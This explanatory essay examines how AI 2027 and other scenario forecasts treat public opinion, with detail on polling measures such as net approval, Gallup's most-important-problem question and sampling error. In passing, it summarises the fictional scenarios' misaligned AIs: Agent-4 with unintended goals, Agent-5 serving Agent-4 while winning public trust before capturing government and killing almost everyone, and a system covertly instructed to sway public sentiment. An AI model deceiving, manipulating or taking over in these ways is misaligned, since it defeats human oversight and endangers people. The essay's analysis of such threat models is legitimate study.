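# Public opinion and mass reaction in AI narrative forecasts

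## What a narrative forecast is and how opinion is measured

A narrative forecast, or scenario, is a dated story of how AI development might go, offered as a forecast and not only as fiction. Most forecasters give a probability or a date for a single event. Scenario writers connect many events, month by month, so that readers can follow how one leads to the next and object at the point where the story stops being believable. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025. It describes how OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AI systems that take over AI research and, by the end of 2027, has one that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

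AI 2027 predicts how the public will react to AI as well as how the technology will develop. In the scenario, Americans come to see AI as a Big Tech plot to take their jobs. The White House knows this but continues the race, using job training and unemployment insurance to placate people, until a leak in late 2027 changes the politics. Critics have mostly focused on how fast AI improves in the scenario and whether China keeps up. The prediction that the public will dislike AI, with little effect, is hard to judge because scenarios are easy to score unfairly in either direction and the relevant polls measure several different things under similar names.

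### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the one after it, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. In the PDF edition, they describe this as repeatedly asking themselves "what would happen next", and they admit that "much of this is guesswork". They had no particular ending in mind the first time through, and the result was the race ending. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards by looking for the most likely route to a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The slowdown ending is a weaker forecast than the rest because they chose its outcome in advance.

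The authors say they based their guesses on trend extrapolation, expert feedback from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises. The *About Us* page of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, gives slightly different counts, with more than a dozen exercises behind the text and over 30 run in all. Each exercise is a four-hour simulation for 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027, when an American company has a superhuman coder and China has a stolen copy. Past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Such people are well placed to guess what a company or a ministry would do next, but it is less clear that they know how members of the public would react.

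*AI 2027* states its goal as "predictive accuracy", and in a footnote Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they are not recommending what they predict and hope it does not happen. But Inference Magazine's reviewer recommended reading it as both a forecast and speculative fiction, and Jasmine Sun, interviewing Kokotajlo, introduced scenario writing as a method for both truth-seeking and advocacy. Even so, the stated goal makes it fair to check the forecast for accuracy.

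AI 2027 becomes less certain the further ahead it forecasts. Through 2026, it mostly extrapolates straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. It warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after that, and the AI Futures Project calls April 2027 the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". All the poll figures in the story come later, in July, August and October 2027. The extrapolated trends did not include public opinion, and the published research supplements cover timelines, takeoff speed, computing power, security and the goals of AI systems, but not the public. The opinion figures may be right, but they are best read as informed guesses by people whose expertise is in other fields.

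### The modal path

AI 2027 follows a modal path, the single most likely sequence of events in its authors' view. The mode of a distribution is its highest point, while the median is the point with half the probability on either side. For the arrival of a new technology, the two can be years apart, because the technology can come very late but not much earlier than now. When they published, the authors' modal year for artificial general intelligence was 2027, and their medians were later. Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder that the story places in March 2027.

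The gap widens when events form a chain. If a story has ten forks and the writer takes a branch that is 80% likely at each one, the chance that all ten come out as written is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A modal path can therefore be the most likely story and still be unlikely to happen in full.

A narrative forecast also systematically leaves out events that are each less likely than not. A writer called Yitzi answered *AI 2027* with an alternative timeline in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow AI down. The AI Futures Project replied, in a follow-up post on reactions and criticism, that this could well happen. If a crash, a war and public unrest each have a 30% chance, all three stay out of the story, although at least one of them will probably occur.

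Public unrest is on that list of omitted shocks, so its absence from the scenario is not a prediction of calm, and a wave of riots in 2027 would not by itself prove the authors wrong. Most of the omitted shocks would slow AI down, which is part of why the team's median dates were later than its modal one. A reader who mistakes the modal path for an average of the possible futures will therefore think the public matters less than the authors believe.

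Scoring a narrative forecast takes judgement. Jan Kulveit has bet the AI 2027 team that their scenario will prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The two sides agreed to let some subset of three named people and the top three AI systems of the day decide the bet, rather than a formula. The fairest way to test the story's claims about the public is probably to take those that specify a number or a mechanism (a level of disapproval, a share of worried voters, a government that placates the public and carries on) and compare each with the closest available measurement.

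### Net approval

In July 2027, in the story, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure. The authors sum this up as a net approval of −35, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove:

$$25 - 60 = -35 \text{ percentage points}$$

The main weakness of net approval is that it leaves out people who are unsure. A company with 5% approving, 40% disapproving and 55% unsure also scores −35, but most of the public is undecided about it. The size of the undecided group depends partly on the pollster. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI 2026) offers four answers from "very favorable" to "very unfavorable" and a fifth, "not sure/never heard of", then subtracts the total unfavorable share from the total favorable share. In an NBC News survey of registered voters, reported by The Blaze, 26% felt positive about AI and 46% negative. That is a net of −20, with 28% in neither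 group, nearly twice the share who are unsure about OpenBrain in AI 2027.

Approval and favourability also differ slightly. Pollsters measure approval by asking people how well someone is doing a job, and favourability by asking how they feel about that person in general. Kokotajlo and colleagues use "net approval" in July and "net favorability" in August, when the figure is falling towards −40, as if they were one series. This is harmless in a story, but combining the two measures in real polling can create an apparent trend where none exists.

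### Salience and the most important problem

Net approval measures the direction of opinion, but not how much people care. Researchers use the term salience for how high an issue ranks among people's concerns, whichever side they take on it. Opinion can lean heavily to one side on an issue with low salience, and a politician can safely ignore a view that most voters hold but few vote on. In a January 2026 survey of 8,559 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026), pessimists about AI's long-term impact on society outnumbered optimists by 39% to 18%. Yet AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had climbed more than any other issue over the year.

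The oldest measure of salience is an open question that Gallup asks Americans every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the replies into categories. Interviewers accept more than one answer, so the total can exceed 100% (it was 133% in July 2026). AI 2027 uses this question in its story, in which 20% of Americans name AI after the leak of October 2027.

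The sorting matters because AI has no category of its own. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which did not get above 1% in any month from January to July 2026. An answer like "AI is taking our jobs" could plausibly be sorted under unemployment instead, so the category may well undercount worry about AI.

It is also much harder for an issue to register on an open question than on a ranked list. On Blue Rose Research's list, as Gizmodo reported, AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. On Gallup's open question in July 2026, guns did not reach 1%, while abortion and the environment each stood at 1%. These issues matter in American politics, but few people think of them first when a pollster calls and asks for the country's biggest problem.

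The AI Futures Project forecast that 4% of respondents would name AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* question in 2027, once advanced hacker AIs exist. When a critic thought the team had underrated public anger, it argued that the question is hard to move, since climate change had scored 1% the month before. The figures support that argument for slow, chronic worries but not for sudden events. Immigration rose from 10% in January 2026 to 20% in February, then fell to 8% by May. War in the Middle East rose from almost nothing in February to 8% in April. On Gallup's page for the question, the share naming any economic problem rises from 28% in July to 38% in August, then falls to 31% in September. The question can therefore register a rise to 20%, although immigration started from a higher base than AI has.

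A new worry must also displace an existing one, and which one depends on who is in power. In February, Gallup found that 19% of Republicans and 24% of independents called government the top problem, while the share of Democrats was far higher. Gallup has also asked about the top national problem in 107 countries, and Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that politics came first in only nine, including the United States.

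Polls taken before an event are a poor guide to salience after it. In a discussion of voters and AI in the American magazine The Argument, the pollster Lakshya Jain recalled how the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights. Surveys had shown that ending it was unpopular, but until it happened they gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022.

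### Sampling error

Pollsters interview about a thousand people and infer the rest. For a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{D\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $D$, the design effect, is the price of weighting. Pollsters count some respondents for more than others so that the sample matches the population, and this makes the result noisier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults on AI in June and July 2026 with a design effect of 1.67. Without weighting the margin would be ±2.7 points, and with it the margin is ±3.48, as if the centre had interviewed about 790 people. In each half of the sample, some 650 people, it is close to ±5.

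Net approval is even noisier, because a sample with too many people on one side tends to have too few on the other. With OpenBrain at 25% approval and 60% disapproval, a poll of 1,000 people with Annenberg's design effect would have a margin of error of about ±7 points on the net figure. Two such polls would need to differ by nearly 10 points to give confidence that opinion had changed, so a pair of ordinary polls could not reliably detect the story's fall from −35 towards −40.

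Polls measure small shares with a smaller margin of error. Gallup's overall margin is ±4 points on 1,200 interviews, but for a problem that 4% of people name, it is about ±1.5 points. A rise from 1% to 4% is therefore meaningful, even though it looks small.

### Wording, and what the question is about

No formula gives the size of the error caused by question wording. Gallup warns alongside its results that wording can introduce error or bias, and this effect can easily be larger than the sampling error. Blue Rose Research's respondents were at net −21 on AI's long-term impact on society. Asked whether AI would be mostly beneficial or harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans, 17% said beneficial and 69% said harmful, a net of −52. Neither figure is the true one, and the second question introduces a premise that many people would not have had in mind. AI 2027 describes a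 world where that premise has come true.

The answer format also matters. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults, then transcribed and categorised them. This method captures mixed feelings that tick-box answers miss, but the analyst has to choose the categories.

Survey answers also depend on what the question asks about, and much commentary on "what the public thinks of AI" overlooks this. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey that Semafor reported in 2026, nearly four in ten American adults said that AI does more harm than good, and only 27% said that they trust businesses to use it responsibly. The other 73% outnumber those who consider AI harmful on balance, so at least a third of adults withhold trust from businesses without saying that AI does more harm than good.

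Even that second question is about firms that use AI, whereas OpenBrain makes it. The rating of OpenAI is a closer match. The AI Futures Project put it at −24 in the weeks after publication, when it was defending its guess that OpenBrain would be unpopular. A question about a data centre near the respondent's home measures something different, which is opinion of a building that needs land, power and water. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and likes the company behind it can still vote against the building at a council meeting.

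## The public in AI 2027, month by month

*AI 2027* gives the public little space, with a few sentences for late 2026 and almost nothing for the first half of 2027, when AI systems take over OpenBrain's research. Most of the figures come between July and October 2027, several of them in footnotes. The table lists Kokotajlo and colleagues' main dated claims about Americans, all of them forecasts about fictional events. "Shared" marks the storyline before the two endings split.

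| Date in the story | Claim about the public | Storyline |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers; 10,000 people at an anti-AI protest in Washington | Shared |
| July 2027 | 25% approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove, 15% are unsure; 10% of Americans consider an AI "a close friend" | Shared |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's net favourability is falling towards −40 | Shared |
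| October 2027 | 20% name AI as the country's most important problem; AI does 25% of the remote jobs of 2024; unemployment is up one point in a year | Shared |
| November 2027 | Most Americans support negotiating with China | Race |
| December 2027 | A holiday season of "incredible optimism" | Race |
| March 2028 | Voters mostly want AI to stop; OpenBrain's net approval is about −20 | Slowdown |
| Mid-2028 | People losing their jobs are "happy to be replaced" | Race |
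| July 2028 | A treaty with China gets a "rapturous welcome" | Slowdown |
| October 2028 | People losing their jobs are "happy to be replaced" | Slowdown |

These dates may well be too early. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in the story. If that pace held from April 2025, the 30 months to October 2027 would become about 46, and the leak would happen in early 2029. Most of the claims about the public depend on what AI can do at the time, so a calm autumn in 2027 would count against them only if AI were as capable as the story supposes. A delay would also move the leak from a year before a presidential election to just after one, and that election is important in the slowdown ending.

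### Job fear and secrecy

In late 2026, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, a cheap, adaptable model, and the mainstream view is no longer that the AI hype might fade. AI has begun to take some jobs and create others. The stock market rises 30% over the year, and people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. Junior software engineers struggle, because AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches. Many people fear that the next wave of systems will take their jobs, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

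The protesters seem to be reacting more to expected job losses than to jobs already lost. AI 2027 does not say who organises the protest, what it demands or whether anyone in government responds. The only other mention of anti-AI protests is in a footnote about how strange the news has become by 2027, which also lists AIs that claim to be sentient and people who fall in love with AIs.

The most capable systems drop out of public view in January 2027, when OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues count 250 people who know what it can do, 200 at the company and 50 in government. AI safety researchers had long warned about companies using AI internally to speed up AI research, but OpenBrain cites the danger as a reason not to inform the public.

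As research gets faster, the same delay leaves the public further behind. In June 2027, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month, and by September it makes a year's worth every week. Someone who hears about new systems two months late would be about two years of progress behind in June and more than eight in September, measured at the old pace.

Secrecy also postpones job losses, the harm that people fear most. The President's advisers wonder in May whether an economic crisis is coming, but they have some time because employers cannot replace workers with a system that OpenBrain has not released. The government treats AI as urgent before the public does. In February, AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities because Agent-2 is so useful for hacking. A fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem eight months later,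 in October.

### Dislike and placation

In July 2027, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releases Agent-3-mini. Hiring of programmers has nearly stopped, video games get lifelike characters, and investors pour money into startups. "It's not popular," Kokotajlo and colleagues write, because the public "still thinks of AI as a Big Tech plot to steal their jobs". The word "still" suggests that people already felt this way and that a very useful product does not change their minds.

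The same passage includes the 10%, mostly young people, who call an AI a close friend. This figure is compatible with the 25% who approve of OpenBrain, since all of the 10% could be among them, and a person can also be fond of a chatbot while disliking its maker. But the story never connects the two figures. Nobody in it comes to like OpenBrain through using its products until much more capable systems arrive, an assumption that critics have questioned.

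In August, the White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular but believes it will "catastrophically lose to China" if it stops developing AI. It offers job training and unemployment insurance and points to a booming stock market. Officials then "focus entirely on winning the arms race". The job training and unemployment insurance address people's worries about their jobs but do nothing to slow AI down.

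AI 2027 does not make clear whether placating the public works. OpenBrain's rating keeps falling, but nothing forces the White House to change course before October. The story gives no budget for the programmes and no number of people helped, so this part of the forecast would be hard to score. Almost any government facing layoffs would offer something similar. AI 2027 makes a more specific prediction that officials will read the polls correctly and keep to their course anyway.

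### The leak

In September, OpenBrain has a new system, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. The company's safety researchers find signs that it is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times in October, and the public hears about Agent-4 for the first time. The article also reports that the system can help make biological weapons, persuade people and automate most white-collar jobs.

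In AI 2027, the October 2027 leak of a memo about OpenBrain's misaligned AI "sparks a massive backlash", with help from Chinese and Russian propaganda bots. Congress sends subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority.

By October, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones, and economists disagree about the overall effect. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe unemployment as still well within its historic range, so the backlash does not depend on mass unemployment. The public has already disliked AI for at least a year, mostly over jobs, and in October people learn new information about it.

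The backlash helps push the White House, which was already nervous about the speed of progress, to set up an Oversight Committee of government representatives and OpenBrain's leaders. The White House then tells the public that the company was out of control but that the government has fixed this. Officials also consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but drop the idea after intense protests from OpenBrain's employees. These are the only protests before the vote that visibly change a decision.

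### How 4% fits with 20%

The scenario's narrative and footnotes give only one number for Gallup's question, 20% in October 2027. In their post on reactions to the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues give a forecast of 4% for 2027, which appears in neither place and may come from the information panel on the website.

Taken literally, the two forecasts conflict, because October is part of 2027. Treating the 4% as an average for the year does not help much. If 20% named AI in each of the last three months, those months alone would bring the yearly average to

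$$\frac{3 \times 20}{12} = 5\%$$

even if nobody named AI from January to September. The average could be 4% only if concern fell away again within about two months.

The forecasts are consistent if the 4% describes the months before the leak and the 20% describes what follows, which is probably what the authors meant. They offered the 4% as the response to advanced hacker AIs, which exist in the story from early 2027, and one of their reasons was that AI's scariest capabilities would stay secret. That reason no longer applies once the memo is in the newspaper. On this reading, the leak alone raises salience fivefold, and the authors would expect a low figure in the summer of 2027. The post gives no month, though, and including one would have avoided the confusion.

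Other forecasters' estimates fall between the two numbers. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has a question about Gallup's result for January 2028, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025). The estimate was 19.3% in August 2025 and had fallen to 11.7% by July 2026. The reasons listed for a low figure included that people care more about the economy, immigration and government, and that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5%. These forecasters had to allow for the chance that no leak happens, so their number should be lower than one that assumes a leak.

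### The slowdown ending

The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down, which Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, later shuts it down, and builds a less capable system whose reasoning humans can read. The President and the chief executive publicly promise to take safety seriously.

These promises leave the public "not placated". People are angrier than before but have no single demand. Opinion is split between shutting AI down and racing faster, and some ask the government to save them while others blame it for the whole problem. Congress passes a few payments for workers who have lost their jobs, similar to the COVID payments. A footnote adds that AI tops Gallup's list for the first time, at 20%.

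The slowdown is also short. By February 2028, job losses are accelerating and populists across the political spectrum want stricter controls, but the President chooses to race under a strategy called "We win, they lose". In March, AI is voters' top issue and most of them want it to stop, but every candidate instead promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe. The Vice President campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence. In April, OpenBrain has a superintelligence that its researchers hope is safe.

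OpenBrain's net approval in March is about −20, well above the −40 it was approaching in August. AI 2027 does not explain the recovery. Voters may give the company some credit for accepting oversight, or the change may be an unintended inconsistency. The company's rating improves while more people want its work to stop, so net approval would be a poor guide to what these voters want.

The public mood improves over the summer. In May, OpenBrain releases a superhuman system to the public with instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote that the public does not know about these instructions. Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses their job. In July, the United States and China agree to a treaty negotiated by their AIs, partly because public opinion favours a deal. Americans feel optimistic about AI for the first time in years.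 The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins easily in November.

Some of this goodwill comes from peace, money and a government that has released more information, but some may come from a superhuman system with secret orders to win people over. AI 2027 does not separate these causes, so the election is weak evidence that the public got what it wanted. When people at town halls ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President refers vaguely to a group of experts, and the public is "mostly mollified".

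Fear of the public does restrain the committee once. Its members could use their AI to run the best election campaign in history, but they give both parties equal access. They do this partly out of idealism, partly because they expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if the committee chose the winner, and partly because some members implicitly threaten to blow the whistle.

### The race ending

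In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say what comes of the subpoenas, and the legislators who wanted to stop AI do not appear again.

By November 2027, China's leader is frightened by his researchers' case that AI is misaligned and offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty pausing AI development. The American public mostly supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he nods. This is the clearest case in either ending of a leader overriding majority opinion.

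A month later, public opposition is much weaker. The economy is growing fast, politics has become friendlier and everyone has impressive new apps. Earlier predictions of AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes have not come true, so people dismiss the latest warnings too. AI 2027 calls this probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

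In 2028, Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed to serve Agent-4's interests, is released to the public. People lose their jobs, but the copies of Agent-5 in government handle the transition so well that nobody much minds. The AI safety community is mocked, and even suspicious people often become less wary after long conversations with Agent-5. By 2029, most people collect a luxurious basic income or do token jobs. They know that the AIs could overpower them, but each week without a betrayal adds to their trust. Most of those who are still unhappy choose the new entertainment over complaining online. In early 2030, robot factories spread into the areas where people live. People would once have resisted this, but by now AI has captured the government and the media. A few months later, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

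The reason the public doesn't matter changes as the story goes on. In November 2027, the President knows what people want but cares more about the lead over China. From December, most people have stopped objecting. By 2029, no institution is left that would act for the remaining objectors. This account omits the presidential election of November 2028, which takes up much of the slowdown ending. A public that was furious in October 2027 would have had a chance to vote a year later. Perhaps AI 2027 assumes that it would be too content to use that chance.

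The sentence about people being "happy to be replaced" appears almost word for word in both endings. In the slowdown ending, the AI managing the economy is on the side of the people in charge, but in the race ending it is preparing to kill them. The public is equally content in both, so by this stage its contentment isn't evidence that the AI is safe.

### One public, two outcomes

In AI 2027, secrecy keeps people from learning what the best systems can do, so they judge AI mainly as a threat to their jobs. This makes OpenBrain unpopular, and the White House responds to the complaints about jobs without slowing AI development. Then a leak gives people a much more frightening reason to object. Their anger helps bring OpenBrain under a committee, whose ten members vote to decide what happens next.

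The backlash and the 20% poll result both come before the story splits, so a reader could not predict the ending from the polls before the vote. The committee votes 6–4 to race in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members.

The public still has some influence in AI 2027. The backlash helps create the committee, and public pressure is one of the two reasons for the vote to slow down. But the same pressure fails in the race ending, and the slowdown ending is weak evidence that the authors expect pressure to succeed, because they chose its outcome in advance.

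The people who decide also have a motive to resist slowing down. AI 2027's summary points out that OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials stand to lose a lot of power if they do. A footnote describes Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop the company. Congress issues subpoenas and, in one ending, sends payments, but it does not pass a law limiting AI in either ending.

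The leak is probably the least certain step, since everything after September depends on one employee giving one memo to a newspaper. OpenBrain has tried to prevent this by sidelining or firing staff who sympathise with AI safety. The summary forecasts more generally that the public will probably be unaware of the best systems as superintelligence approaches, leaving a small group to decide with little oversight. If nobody leaks the memo, the 4% could plausibly hold for the rest of 2027, and most Americans would not know there was a decision to make about Agent-4.

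## The public in other AI scenarios

In *AI 2027*, people dislike AI for taking jobs, and a leaked memo turns their dislike into a backlash. In other scenarios, the public has different grievances and different amounts of power. Useful points of comparison are what provokes people, what they do about it, who responds, and whether the course of AI changes.

The stories were written for different purposes, so their answers aren't equally useful as forecasts. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, tried to write the most realistic future he could. Yitz, also known as Yitzi, published *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (2025) three days after AI 2027, as a reply meant only to show that a slower path is possible. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI* so that officials could test policies against a range of futures. The AI Futures Project published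 *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in July 2026 as a recommendation, so the group can assume that the public cooperates, which forecasters can't do.

### Persuasion

Kokotajlo wrote his essay in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In it, the public is mainly a target of persuasion. By 2024, Russia and others use language models to produce propaganda cheaply, and political campaigns train models to write whatever moves readers towards a chosen opinion, using random polling to find out what works. Chatbot makers reward their systems partly for talking users into "better views".

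If campaigns use polls as a training signal, a rise in approval may only show that the training worked. Kokotajlo and his co-authors came back to this idea in AI 2027's slowdown ending, where a superhuman system has secret instructions to improve public sentiment about AI.

People notice what is happening and a bipartisan movement grows, but Russia splits it by setting those who fear censorship against those who fear Russian interference. Kokotajlo adds that America is so polarised that this would more or less have happened anyway. By 2026, various countries have rules against AI propaganda, but the rules have many gaps. A rule might cover Facebook but not the New York Times, or advertisers but not political campaigns. Most people keep to one of four internet territories (the Western Left's, the Western Right's, the Chinese Communist Party's and Putin's) and adopt the opinions promoted there.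 Western politicians are products of the same environment, so their governments are gridlocked.

Evidence of dangerous AI makes little difference to this public. In 2025, researchers discover that some AIs will press "kill all humans" buttons in certain situations, and the press covers it eagerly. Nobody is shocked, because it is just as easy to set up situations in which the AIs refuse. Yet in AI 2027, written by a team that Kokotajlo led, a memo about a misaligned AI causes a massive backlash. The two reactions are compatible, since the memo is about a far more capable system and arrives alongside news about jobs and biological weapons. But people could also dismiss such a memo, as they dismiss the button findings in the earlier story, particularly if they have already read many alarming stories about AI experiments.

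In Kokotajlo's story, public pressure changes what chatbots say but not how fast companies build better ones. When a chatbot offends some group, its members share screenshots, and the company adjusts the training so that the chatbot gives the right answer in future. The story mentions workers who lose their jobs only in passing, as the kind of losers that new technology has often produced. The published story stops in 2026, but in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over.

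The propaganda forecast has not held up well. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, pointed out that many Americans over 40 get their news from television, radio and print. Kokotajlo wrote in a note after ChatGPT's release that he had become a bit less concerned about AI propaganda, though he was "not sure why". Scott Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), praised the essay's accuracy but listed the expected rise in propaganda among its misses. Governments may still become as gridlocked as in the essay, but AI propaganda is now a weaker explanation for such gridlock.

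### Protest and scarcity

Yitz keeps OpenBrain and most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war causes a depression in 2025, and anti-AI sentiment rises sharply. A popular meme promotes the killing of a tech chief executive. Yet almost all the protesters already use AI in some way, and hardly anyone outside the tech world sees it as their main concern because so much else is going wrong.

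The anger grows as particular groups lose something. In early 2026, OpenBrain releases a tool that lets amateurs make photorealistic films, and the film industry and mainstream media turn against AI. People call for federal action, but the tech industry is too well connected for anything major to happen. Later in the year, gamers accuse AI companies of "stealing our GPUs", the chips they need for their computers, and cause "more political unrest than perhaps is warranted". Most scenario writers expect people to get angry about jobs or safety, but the gamers are angry about losing a consumer product.

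In late 2026, China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. With chips scarce and a "groundswell" of anti-AI sentiment, the President issues an executive order limiting the share of chips that OpenBrain can use for itself. The stated purpose is to "leave room for essential non-AI functions". The public had got nothing from Washington months earlier, but the shortage changes this because AI now competes with the rest of the economy for chips, and a president can ration them without taking a position on whether AI is dangerous.

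Protest probably adds little to the delay. China has no such order and pools its resources to overtake the United States, but by late 2027 progress is slowing there too. Computing capacity has reached its limit worldwide, and new chip foundries will take more than four years to build. The loss of TSMC would therefore probably have stopped OpenBrain from growing within a year or so, even if the public had been content. Yitz calls regulation the limiting factor in the United States, however, so the order may bring the slowdown forward.

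The public in this story is still hostile to AI at the end of 2027. People don't like to admit they use it. They blame it for massive job losses and credit politics for the economic recovery, although most economists think AI helped a lot. Activists hope to persuade the American and Chinese leaders to limit new chip factories until researchers have solved alignment. These activists have several extra years because of war and depression, whereas in AI 2027 the public has only weeks between the leak and the committee's vote.

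Yitz doesn't consider this the most likely future. If its three shocks were independent and each had the 30% chance that Kokotajlo and colleagues used as an illustration, all three would happen with a probability of

$$0.3^3 = 2.7\%$$

The real figure should be higher because the shocks cause or worsen one another. In Yitz's story, the war causes the chip shortage, which makes the unrest worse.

### Anger about open models

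CFG wrote five scenarios with two endings each, arranged by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In the "Plateau" scenario, progress slows because AI companies run short of good training data. The endings diverge in mid-2027, when FrontierAI, the fictional leading AI company, finishes a huge training run. In "A bright winter", the result disappoints and investors pull out. The slower pace gives most people time to adapt, and by 2029 they increasingly see AI as just another tool.

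In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. OmniAI, which makes open-weight models that anyone can download and modify, matches it four months later and releases its own system with safeguards against malicious retraining. Civil society groups call for regulation, but governments, especially in the EU, are unconvinced because open models let public services use AI while keeping sensitive data safe.

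A research collective breaks the safeguards on open models in December 2027. Hackers use the unrestricted versions to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments, and disinformation spreads. Public concern turns into outrage at the whole AI sector, since few people distinguish open models from closed ones, and protests break out in major capitals. But nobody can recall the models because copies are already online. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain controls Agent-4 and could switch it off, although the public doesn't know about the system until the leak.

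Governments act in 2028, after hackers have compromised thousands of American servers and the clean-up has cost billions. The United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ floating point operations, a measure of the computing used. The ban reaches well below the frontier, since the largest public models in the story had already used more than ten times that amount by mid-2026. CFG doesn't separate the effect of the protests from that of the attacks. The attacks seem to have mattered more, because the laws came only after the damage had become a problem between countries.

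The ban limits who can publish AI but does not make it less capable. Although people were angry with the entire industry, companies with closed models gain a lucrative new market by releasing more powerful cyber defence systems that small firms have to buy.

The public is much calmer in CFG's "Big AI" scenario. By 2026, people rely on AI for planning, writing and company, and their scepticism fades. Deepfake crises still push the United States towards restricting open models in 2027, and a few large companies consolidate their control. The scenario with an outraged public leads to similar restrictions, which suggests that public mood does not drive them.

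CFG warns that many people underestimate how much society may resist the changes AI brings. But it chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, so including a backlash ending doesn't indicate how likely a backlash is.

### What Plan A needs from voters

In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander, who contributed some of the text but was speaking for himself, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave as the authors actually expect. American public opinion is therefore partly a premise of the plan, and the useful question is how much support the plan requires.

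The early chapters read more like a forecast. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, a company's summary of the scenario, describes an America in 2027 with 165 million human workers and millions of AI agents. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028, data centres under construction cost twice as much as the entire US military budget, and AI is the biggest topic of the presidential election. Both candidates try out "increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", and five plans emerge:

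- Plan A is a verified slowdown agreed with China.
- Plan B is to fight China, including by sabotaging its AI projects, to gain time.
- Plan C spends America's lead on safety.
- Plan D is a race to superintelligence with light rules.
- Plan S shuts everything down.

The public's role at this stage is to keep asking what candidates will do. According to Alexander, a series of "Mythos moments", alarming events named after an Anthropic model, convinces the government. A "hypothetical wise statesman president" then proposes the deal. AI 2027's slowdown ending has a rather similar electorate in March 2028, but no candidate there promises to stop AI. Most of the difference between the two stories seems to come from the president.

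Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, placed the president's decision in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that it is still worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

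Public anger could also lead to a different policy. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if AI is the top issue and people dislike the companies, candidates will try to outdo each other and the simplest proposal will win. The reader expects this to be a government takeover of the AI companies, and cites Prohibition as proof that American politics can produce drastic measures. The objection is a good one, because voters who put AI first do not necessarily want a treaty with China, and Plan A is much harder to explain at a rally than nationalisation.

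The support also has to last, because a deal made in 2029 must survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 to reach 2040. Alexander argues against going too slowly because agreements tend to collapse. One of his examples is the Iran nuclear deal, which he says barely lasted two years. The United States left that deal after a change of president, so voters are one of the risks to Plan A.

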